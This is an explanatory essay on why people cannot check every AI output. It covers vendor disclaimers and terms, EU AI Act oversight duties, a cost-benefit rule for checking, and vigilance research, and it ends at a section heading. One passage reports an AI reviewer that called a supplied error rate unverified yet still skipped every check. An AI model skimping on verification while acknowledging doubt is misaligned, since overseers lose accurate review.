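# Why users cannot continuously check AI outputs, and how design can help

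## What users are asked to check, and the argument that they cannot

Generative AI systems write text, code and other material on request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The same companies also offer agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and may open files, run programs or send messages. All of these systems make mistakes. A chatbot may give a wrong date or an invented citation in the same assured prose as a correct answer, an error usually called a hallucination. Developers cannot yet prevent such errors, so they ask users to look for them.

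### Auditing and overreliance

Auditing means examining an AI output or action for errors before relying on it. Continuous auditing means doing this for every output. Someone who copies an AI-written figure into a budget and discovers a month later that it was wrong has not audited it, because they relied on it before checking. Reading an answer and finding it plausible is not auditing either, because the reader has compared it only with their own expectations.

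How much work checking takes depends on the output. To check a chat answer, the user splits it into claims, finds a source for each that does not depend on the model, and compares the claim with the source. If the question was how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator, a food safety agency's website may settle it. An answer about a tenant's rights after a rent increase may contain half a dozen claims, some of which are true only in certain countries, and the user may have to read a statute.

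A long report requires much more of that work, along with additional checks. The user has to find out whether each cited source exists and supports the sentence that cites it, whether the totals add up, and whether the conclusion follows. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page shows that a fact is missing.

Code is easier to audit in one respect, because a programmer can run it. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an unusual input or leak private data.

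With an agent, the user has to check a sequence of actions: which files the agent changed, what it sent and to whom, and whether it had permission. The agent's own summary is weak evidence because it may leave out a failure. A user can check a chat answer before using it, but a payment or a file deletion takes effect at once, so the user has to check such actions before the agent takes them. This is why many agents stop and ask for approval.

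Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. A person who accepts a hundred correct answers unchecked has taken a risk but has not overrelied, so measuring overreliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong as well as observing behaviour. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call automatic endorsement of AI output the dominant way teams of people and AI fail. They caution that the largest synthesis of experiments on such teams draws mostly on studies of older and simpler systems, so its results may not apply to current ones.

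### What companies tell users

The shortest instruction is the standing footnote in Gemini conversations, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it," which BGR reproduces in *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. The companies' help pages go into more detail and mostly advise users to check selectively. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* asks users to check "important information" and to always verify quotes, data, technical information and references to external documents. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* advises users to scrutinise high-stakes answers and to review the cited sources when Claude has searched the web. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* singles out responses about people for double-checking.

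The contracts are stricter. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make business customers "solely responsible" for that evaluation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has the broadest wording, under which users agree that they should not rely on any outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy." Taken literally, that means continuously auditing every output and everything an agent does.

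Lawyers write such clauses to limit liability, even if nobody takes them literally. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclaim warranties in the same documents and, as far as the law allows, cap what they owe a consumer at $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic counts six months of payments and OpenAI counts twelve. A user who skips a check and suffers a loss will therefore usually bear most of it, even without having read the terms. Microsoft went further, telling consumers not to rely on its Copilot assistant for important advice and describing it as "for entertainment purposes only." ITPro reported that the company has since confirmed that this description needs updating.

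Nick Turley, the OpenAI executive in charge of ChatGPT, said in 2025 that the company would keep telling users to double-check answers until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains," according to The Free Press Journal. Under that policy, users will still be told to check as errors become steadily rarer, and people find checking hardest to keep up when errors are rare.

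In *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, Microsoft presents Gemini's disclaimer as an example of a technique that could reduce overreliance. It also warns that such techniques can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law makes the advice a duty for a narrower class of systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of 27 July 2026). According to the Commission, these include systems used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control, as well as AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Article 14 does not apply when someone asks a chatbot to explain a contract or draft a letter.

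Under the Article, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Its overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
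- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or halt the system safely.

The AI Act defines automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on output. Psychologists usually use the term more narrowly, to mean favouring an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming the bias in a statute. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they could not find the reason in the legislative history. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility between providers and deployers does not match the causes of the bias.

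Most of Article 14 concerns what overseers must be able to do, and it doesn't set how many outputs they must examine. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Checking every output is at least conceivable here, because each output is a single match and the law requires two people to examine it.

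These duties do not yet apply. The European Union set new dates for them in a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed high-risk areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

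### The argument in premises

Both the contracts and the statute assume a person who has attention to spare. The case against continuous auditing starts from that assumption:

1. Every check takes time and attention.
2. A person's attention is limited, and it weakens during long periods of monitoring.
3. AI systems produce more output than their users can examine.
4. When errors are rare, users have little reason to check any particular output, and few cues to tell them which one is wrong.
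5. Therefore continuous auditing fails, even for users who are willing and competent.

"Fails" covers two outcomes. Some outputs go unexamined, or the user examines all of them so thinly that errors get through.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst receives 200 factual claims a day from an AI assistant, and 2% of them are wrong. Each check takes two minutes and always gives the right verdict. The analyst would need 400 minutes, or six hours and forty minutes, to check everything and would find four errors, which is 100 minutes of work per error. The other 196 checks would confirm claims that were already correct. The analyst would have almost no working day left to use the answers.

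The first premise is hard to dispute, though people often leave checking out of their estimates. Margondai and colleagues discuss a widely repeated claim that AI models complete professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people do. They point out that the figure counts only the cost of running the model and omits the work of specifying the task, verifying the result and fitting it into other work. The two minutes in the example are an average, since confirming a date might take twenty seconds and confirming a court's reasoning might take an hour.

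The second premise, that attention is limited, does not assume that users are lazy. People with limited time commonly accept an option that is good enough, which is called satisficing and can be a sensible way to choose. Attention also weakens over time, a separate effect that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It would affect the analyst even on a day with enough hours for all 200 checks.

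How convincing the third premise is depends on the user. It is most convincing for people using agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents' intermediate steps arrive faster than people can meaningfully review them. The premise is weakest for occasional users. Margondai and colleagues cite Pew Research Center survey figures in which only 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. Someone who asks a chatbot two short questions a week could check both answers in full, so the premise is false for that person.

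The fourth premise is that users have little motive to check and little evidence of when they should. Suppose the analyst spends forty minutes a day checking twenty claims chosen at random. Those checks will catch an average of 0.4 errors a day, and on about 65% of days they will catch none. Checking will then seem like a waste of effort to the analyst, even though three or four errors a day get into the work. The text gives little warning of these errors. OpenAI tells users that a model may express high confidence in an incorrect answer, and Anthropic has users acknowledge in its consumer terms that an output can seem accurate because of its detail or specificity. These are awkward admissions for companies that leave the checking to users, since people commonly judge a human informant by confidence and detail.

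Better models make fewer errors, but checking all their outputs takes just as long. If the error rate in the example falls from 2% to 0.5%, the analyst faces one error a day instead of four, and continuous auditing still takes 400 minutes to find it.

Faster checking helps more. At thirty seconds per claim, checking all 200 takes 100 minutes, which a careful professional might accept for important work. Lack of time would then no longer rule out checking, so the argument would depend on the psychological claims in premises 2 and 4 that attention would flag over 200 near-identical checks and that the analyst would lose the motive to continue. Without experimental support for those claims, the argument would show only that heavy users run out of time.

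Other software can also do some of the checking. A program can recalculate every total in a report or confirm that each cited document exists, without tiring. If the checker is an AI model, though, its results are also AI outputs, and the user has to decide how much to rely on them.

### Checking some outputs instead of all

The conclusion applies only to continuous auditing. A person may still be able to check some outputs well, and most of the help-page advice already suggests checking selectively, since it refers to important information and high-stakes answers. The argument is also not a reason to avoid AI systems, since the analyst's assistant is right 98% of the time and many human sources are right less often.

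Users who check selectively need a way to choose which claims to check. Stakes are the easier guide, because users often know which claims would do damage if they were false. An error in a drug's dose, for example, matters more than an error in the year it came to market. Likelihood of error is harder to judge from the page, for the reasons given under premise 4. The analyst with forty minutes can make twenty checks a day, which catch 0.4 errors on average if the claims are chosen at random. If some signal placed all four errors among the twenty most doubtful claims, checking those twenty would catch all four.

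## Bounded rationality and when a check is worth its cost

An analyst with time for twenty checks has to decide which twenty to make, and deciding also takes time. Bounded rationality is the study of how people choose, and how they should choose, when time, knowledge and computing power are limited. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 for an idea he had published in 1955.

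### Satisficing

Economists in the 1950s modeled an "economic man" who knows all his options, can put a value on every outcome and picks the option with the highest expected value. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make such calculations, or could make them, in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure, in which a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and takes the first option that leads to a satisfactory one.

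Simon's example is the sale of a house. The owner regards $15,000 as acceptable and has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. To calculate the best asking price, the owner would need to know the probability of every offer on every future day. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. The standard for an acceptable option, which Simon called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions and estimated that it cut about 10<sup>24</sup> possible continuations to fewer than a hundred.

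Simon began calling this satisficing in 1956. It works well for the house seller, who can read the price on each offer. A chatbot user who accepts the first plausible answer may accept a wrong one, so it is safer to settle for a good-enough check, for instance by deciding in advance that one independent source is enough to confirm a date.

### Attention as the scarce resource

In 1971 Simon turned to the supply of information, in an essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. His neighbours' two pet rabbits had multiplied, and he remarked that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information uses up attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the people who receive it. Simon suggested that newspaper readers include the hours they spend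 reading when they work out what their paper costs them.

Another of his examples, reproduced by Caulfield (2018) in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, is a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches could cope with the larger volume.

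Simon concluded that a new computer or department saves other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An AI summary that turns fifty pages into one meets this condition, unless the reader has to go back to the fifty pages to check it.

The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, thought Simon was too eager to throw information away. Deutsch argued that people use memory to interpret new information, so they need to keep more information than the immediate task seems to require. His point also applies to checking, because someone who knows a subject often notices that a figure looks wrong before looking anything up.

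### Three readings of limited rationality

Later researchers took Simon's idea in different directions, and they would judge the analyst's unchecked claims differently.

Some researchers treat the limits as defects and list the ways people fall short of the economist's ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes one such finding, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people give small stated probabilities too much weight. Users who read that a system is wrong 2% of the time might therefore check more than they need to. But the distortion seems to disappear when people learn a probability from repeated experience, which is how most users form a view of an AI system.

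Other researchers study whether a rule of thumb suits its environment, an approach called ecological rationality. For example, a bird that picks insects off leaves does better than one that catches them in the air if few insects are flying. Simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones. The Encyclopedia cites research in which adding up a few equally weighted indicators predicted new cases better than a fitted statistical model when data were scarce. For an AI user, "check every quotation and every number" is a good rule if the system's errors cluster in quotations and numbers. If an updated model makes its errors elsewhere, the rule will miss them, and the user may not notice.

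A third group asks how best to use limited resources, an approach cognitive scientists call resource-rational analysis. The closest counterpart in economics is rational inattention, associated with Christopher Sims, in which a person with limited attention chooses how much information to take in. In an example the Encyclopedia quotes from the statistician Leonard Savage, someone betting on a remote digit of π could compute it, but that would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. On this view, leaving an answer unchecked can be the right decision even if the answer later proves wrong.

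### The break-even rule

The resource-based approach leads to a simple rule for checking. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, and *L* the loss that finding it would avoid. Let *c* be the time and effort a user spends to find out whether the output is correct. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, here minutes.

Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the user pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is worth making when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

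*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If 2% of the analyst's claims are wrong and a two-minute check finds 80% of errors, the break-even loss is 2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8), or 125 minutes. The check is worth doing for a figure that would lead to a day of renegotiating a contract if it were wrong, but not for one in private notes that would take ten minutes to correct. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the break-even loss rises to 1,250 minutes, almost 21 hours.

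The same reasoning applies to the choice between a quick check and a thorough one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a version for checks between the steps of an automated process, in which a stronger check must catch enough extra errors to justify the extra resources it uses. Suppose the analyst could replace the two-minute check with a five-minute check that finds 95% of errors. The additional three minutes would catch another 15% of errors, which would be worthwhile only if a missed error wasted more than 1,000 minutes.

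The rule assumes that the user will rely on the output unless a check finds an error. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) adds the option of ignoring the output. In Kuhle's model, readers of research papers know only each author's reputation, which represents the chance that a paper is correct. They ignore papers by authors with low reputations and trust those by authors with high reputations, and only the papers in between are worth verifying. As AI makes papers easier to write, readers have more papers to assess with the same amount of attention. They then verify a narrower range of papers, ignoring more work by unknown authors and trusting more work by established authors without checking it.

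Limited attention also changes what *c* means. If an analyst has forty minutes and each check takes two, *c* also includes the expected loss that another check could have avoided in the same time. More claims may pass the break-even test than the twenty the analyst has time to check. The analyst does best to rank claims by expected loss avoided per minute of checking and work down the list until time runs out.

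### Why better systems get checked less

When *p* falls and nothing else changes, fewer outputs are worth checking. A user who then checks less is following the rule but may let more errors through.

Suppose the analyst has 100 claims, each of which takes two minutes to check and would lose the analyst 200 minutes if wrong. At an error rate of 2%, they are all worth checking. Two are wrong on average, and checking catches 80% of errors, so an average of 0.4 errors get through. Then a new model halves the error rate. The break-even loss rises to 250 minutes, so the analyst stops checking, and an average of one error gets through. The expected loss from errors rises from 80 minutes to 200, but the analyst still saves time overall, because the old total was 280 minutes, including 200 spent checking. For fewer errors to reach the finished work after checking stops, the error rate would have had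 to fall to less than a fifth of its old level.

That example has only one kind of check, which the user either makes or skips. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the worker choose how long to look, with each additional minute less likely to turn up an error. A sensible worker stops when the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify another minute. That threshold depends on how much time a missed error wastes and how hard errors are to find, not on how good the AI was to begin with. Until the model is good enough to leave unchecked, improving it therefore makes the work faster without reducing the errors in the result. In Lijo's example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The worker lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI's own error rate is 2% or 20%. The exact result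 depends on a particular mathematical assumption about how quickly people find errors, and Lijo reports that the rate drifts under other assumptions.

Total losses can also rise because people use a better system more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency whose improved screening halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half. Losses can likewise rise if users give a more reliable system more consequential work, since a lower *p* may not offset a higher *L*.

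Users who overestimate a system fare worst. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task, but the additional errors leave the worker 33.5 minutes worse off overall. Underestimating the system by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes, so it is better to err on the side of suspicion.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker with fixed hours who can review each project carefully or complete more projects. The worker knows the AI's size but overestimates how much size improves its results. As the AI grows, the worker cuts back on review too quickly, and over some range of sizes the worker and the AI together complete fewer successful projects than they did with a smaller AI.

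### Unknown error rates and stakes

To apply the rule, a user needs a value for *p*, and can estimate it by checking a large sample. Lijo uses a standard statistical approximation: dividing three by an error rate gives roughly the number of consecutive error-free checks a user needs to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Showing that the analyst's assistant is wrong less than 2% of the time takes about 150 error-free checks. Showing that it is wrong less than 0.2% of the time takes about 1,500, or 50 hours of work at two minutes each. The count starts again when the developer replaces the model or the user moves to a different kind of task.

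Everyday experience is a poor basis for estimating the error rate *p*. Qi and Wang point out that AI performance varies widely between tasks, that new models arrive within months, and that people often find out whether an AI was right only when they followed its advice. Users who rarely check also mistake undiscovered errors for correct answers, so they will tend to underestimate *p*, which gives them a reason to check even less.

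Lijo tested the effect of a false error rate on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. In one experiment, 30% of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer made lookups on every draft and missed no errors. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in errors. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing. These results come from one AI model following stated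 time values, and people may behave differently.

*L* is often no easier to estimate. The loss depends on what happens to an output later, and a rough figure from somebody's notes can end up in a contract. Some losses also can't sensibly be measured in minutes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when a user should confirm the steps of an agent's task, measuring only time. It recommends that later work consider mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system appears to be. These would in effect override the rule where a mistake would be very damaging or impossible to undo.

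Even with good estimates, applying the rule takes effort. If the analyst spent fifteen seconds weighing each of 200 claims, that would take fifty minutes, more than the forty available for checking. It might then make sense to choose which claims to weigh, but choosing also takes time. Savage suspected that any theory that tried to account for the effort of thinking would end in paradox.

Satisficing is a practical alternative, and Simon noted that his procedure doesn't require people to estimate the cost of further information. A user can adopt a few standing rules, such as always confirming drug doses and payment details, instead of working out each time whether a check is worthwhile. For other outputs, a quick check can decide which ones need a thorough check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses this approach mathematically. When a thorough check is worth using at all, the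 best policy has two cut-offs: accept outputs that score well on the quick check, reject those that score badly, and use the thorough check on those in between. The policy works only as well as the quick check, which for many users is an impression of how plausible the text sounds.

### Correlated errors

The calculations so far treat errors as independent, but AI errors often share a cause. Suppose the analyst's 200 claims come from fifty sources, four claims from each, and the day's four errors all come from one source that the assistant misread. If each check is reliable, twenty checks on claims chosen at random would catch 0.4 errors on average. Twenty checks spread over twenty different sources have a 40% chance of finding an error from the misread source. Finding one error is a reason to raise *p* for every claim from the same source. If the analyst then checks the other three claims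 from that source, the average rises to 1.6 errors caught, and the extra checks take at most six minutes.

Correlation is more harmful when it links the output to the check. The value of *d* assumes that the check can fail independently of the original answer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because a checker with the same weaknesses will miss the same mistakes. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Asking a second chatbot is therefore a much weaker check than that chatbot's accuracy score suggests.

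Published sources can have the same problem. Kuhle considers a large body of papers, some written independently and the rest repeating a single AI's answer. If independent papers are right 80% of the time and the AI is wrong, most papers will be wrong once more than 37.5% of them repeat the AI. A user who counts agreeing sources would then find that most of them support the error.

### When someone else bears the loss

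Whether a check is worthwhile under this rule depends on whose loss *L* measures. A worker who bears only a tenth of the damage from an error has reason to make the two-minute check only when the total damage exceeds 1,250 minutes, but their employer or client would want it made once the damage exceeds 125 minutes.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between workers and institutions. The workers in the model make no mistakes of judgement and weigh their own effort against their own rewards. A slightly better AI can lead such a worker to stop doing a task by hand and delegate it without checking the output. If the worker is poor at spotting AI errors, the institution can end up with worse results than before it introduced the AI.

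Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. Over 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of them when working alone and 39.5% with AI help. The AI alone matched the experts in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. The researchers infer that the clinician detected roughly 9% of the AI's errors. One person's results can't be generalized to all clinicians, but they show how a tool can save time while lowering the quality of the work.

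An employer might try to fix this by paying for accurate results. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The break-even rule shows why. A two-minute check with *d* at 0.8 changes the result in 1.6% of cases when *p* is 2%, so the penalty for a missed error has to be worth at least 125 minutes of the worker's time. When *p* is 0.2%, the penalty has to be ten times larger. Huang and colleagues consider paying for verification effort, which in their model leads more workers to check. But the employer has to be able to observe that effort, and recording that someone clicked "approve" is easier than recording whether they read the output.

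### Cheap checks and open-ended checks

Outputs vary greatly in how hard they are to verify. For university mathematics, *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) distinguishes checks that take little effort and have a definite end from checks that require nearly as much competence as producing the work. A student can check an integral mechanically by differentiating the answer. To judge whether an equation is a sensible model of an epidemic, the student has to understand its assumptions and think of alternatives, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

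The next table applies the break-even rule to three kinds of check. The costs and detection rates are invented for illustration.

| Check | Cost (*c*) | Share of errors found (*d*) | Break-even loss at *p* = 2% | Break-even loss at *p* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a total with software | 6 seconds | 100% | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Compare a claim with its source | 2 minutes | 80% | 125 minutes | 1,250 minutes |
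| Reassess a legal argument | 60 minutes | 50% | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |

The quick check is worthwhile for almost any serious use, even at the lower error rate. The open-ended check is hard to justify unless a great deal is at stake, although errors in legal arguments can be expensive.

For professional work, the open-ended part can take up much of the time that AI saves. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from a range of occupations. In the part that Lijo re-analyses, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished version. If the expert reviews every output, the work can't go more than about 3.7 times faster, even with an AI that makes no errors and responds instantly. This limits the practical significance of the earlier claim that AI completes such tasks a hundred times faster than people.

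Most outputs need both kinds of check. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, but deciding whether it supports the argument takes legal judgement. The user may do only the easy check and then treat the whole output as verified. A value of *d* that is accurate for invented citations is far too high for bad reasoning.

Skill affects both *c* and *d*. An experienced programmer may spot in a minute a flaw that a beginner would miss in an hour, and such skills may weaken if people stop using them. Osano proposes that a student's ability to verify AI work independently should limit how much they delegate. The break-even rule supports the same limit for other users. For someone who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error, *d* is close to zero, and no loss is large enough to make their own check worthwhile. They can ask someone qualified to check the output, or do without it.

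## Why attention fails when errors are rare

The break-even rule treats *d*, the chance that a check finds an existing error, as a fixed number, but with a human checker it changes as the work goes on. People detect fewer targets the longer they monitor (the vigilance decrement). They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Both effects matter for someone reading AI output that is nearly always right.

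### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1943 the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

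Mackworth built what is now known as the clock test to imitate the radar screen in a laboratory. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes a blank dial on which a pointer moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead, and the participant had to press a key. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports 12 of these longer movements in 20 minutes, so about 1% of the pointer's movements were targets.

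In a two-hour session described in the US National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. It can start within five minutes if the task is demanding enough, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (McGarry, Neilson and colleagues, 2023). The historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals that participants detected fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to just over 50%.

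Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. Some participants had to wait for a telephone call while they watched the clock. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when a phone message after an hour told them to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft and were told it would enter a danger zone, where they should expect more signals. That briefing made no difference. A permanent footnote telling users to double-check an AI's answers is probably more like the briefing than the telephone call.

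### Competing explanations

Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. The main explanation, depletion, is that monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention, which rest restores. This fits Mackworth's rest-break result and the finding that performance declines faster when targets are harder to tell from the background.

Other researchers blamed underload, arguing that monotonous work makes people absent-minded. In a later version of this explanation, people turn their attention to unrelated thoughts rather than going blank. According to resource-control theory, this mind-wandering is the mind's default state. The supply of attention stays the same throughout the task, but people gradually lose the executive control that keeps it on the task. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) set out to test this theory in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control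 decrement*.

The opportunity-cost model assumes that attention doesn't run out, but that attention used for monitoring can't be used for anything else, such as planning the evening. Once the alternatives seem more valuable than the task, continuing feels like an effort and people shift their attention elsewhere. If this is right, the attention of someone who checks correct answers all day wanders partly because the checking finds so few errors.

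Feedback and rewards can help distinguish between these explanations. If monitoring uses up people's attention, feedback and rewards might raise performance throughout, but they shouldn't stop it from declining unless people also rest. If people still have enough attention but direct it elsewhere, feedback and rewards could keep performance steady.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested whether feedback reduces the decline in attention over time. For nine minutes, 595 students watched characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key when they saw a zero among forwards and backwards Ds. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks of 90 characters, during which one group saw an accuracy score for the block they had just finished. The students' ability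 to tell zeros from Ds fell by 0.17 per block on a standard scale without scores and by 0.03 with them. Both groups had the same rest, so it is hard to explain the difference by depletion.

Robison and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback raised performance without slowing its decline over time, and a few in which feedback had no effect. In others, even false feedback helped, which suggests that feedback works at least partly by motivating people.

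The evidence on whether money helps people sustain attention is more mixed. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016), participants pressed a key for photographs of cities and held back for the 10% that showed mountains. They started with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain, and their accuracy declined as usual over ten minutes. In the other, they would lose all $18 if they pressed for one specially marked mountain, which they believed could appear at any moment. Accuracy then declined less, mainly among people who had done the task before.

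The opportunity-cost model can explain this result. Under the 25-cent rule, the money at stake shrinks as the task goes on, whereas the threat of losing $18 stays constant. Both experiments lasted only about ten minutes, and depletion might matter more over a working day. But Esterman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which performance recovered when researchers offered an incentive after two hours of work, so those participants evidently had attention left.

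Support for resource control is weaker. Luna and colleagues found that, among 617 people doing a 33-minute task, vigilance declined more in those whose executive control also declined more. But the correlations were small, and in an earlier experiment by other researchers, tiring people's executive control beforehand did not affect their vigilance.

An analyst who spends forty minutes a day checking claims should split that time into short sessions, because breaks help whether they restore a supply of attention or just interrupt the monotony. Feedback is harder to arrange. Robison's computer could identify which characters were zeros, but nobody can tell the analyst which errors they missed that morning.

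### Sensitivity and the criterion

The share of targets that people detect is an incomplete measure of how well they monitor. Someone who pressed the key every second would catch every double jump on Mackworth's clock and be no use to anyone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, therefore also counts false alarms, in which a person reports a target that isn't there. From the rates of hits and false alarms it calculates two quantities:

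- **Sensitivity** is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).
- **The criterion** is how much evidence a person requires before reporting a target. It equals −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means that the person is reluctant to report.

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Psychologists write sensitivity as *d*′, which is different from the *d* in the break-even rule.

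Suppose the analyst reads 1,000 claims in a five-day week, 20 of them wrong, and flags any that look suspicious. The next table shows the results for three combinations of sensitivity and criterion.

| Sensitivity | Criterion | Wrong claims flagged (of 20) | Correct claims flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (neutral) | 17 | 155 |
| 2 | 1 (strict) | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 (neutral) | 14 | 302 |

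In the second row, the analyst is as good at recognising errors as in the first, but is less willing to raise an alarm and so misses half the errors. In the third row, the analyst has become worse at recognising errors, and flags fewer wrong claims and more correct ones.

A strict criterion is often sensible. In the table, it produces 32 mistakes, counting both missed errors and false alarms, against 158 for the neutral one. When there are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, an analyst who wants to make as few mistakes as possible would flag a claim only if its appearance is at least 49 times as likely for a wrong claim as for a correct one. But this rule treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed error is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral criterion is best.

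Researchers have not settled why people miss more targets during a long watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter over time, while J. F. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other events, fell. The National Academies chapter concludes that sensitivity declines only in very demanding tasks, such as when targets are faint or events follow each other quickly, and that in other tasks people become more reluctant to report targets.

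A third possibility is that people stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming produces neither hits nor false alarms, which in the calculations is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found evidence of all three changes, and later studies that confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses of attention. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) adds that some vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for this kind of analysis. The right remedy depends on the cause. A warning to be more suspicious may loosen someone's criterion, but it won't help a reader who has stopped taking in the words.

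### The low-prevalence effect

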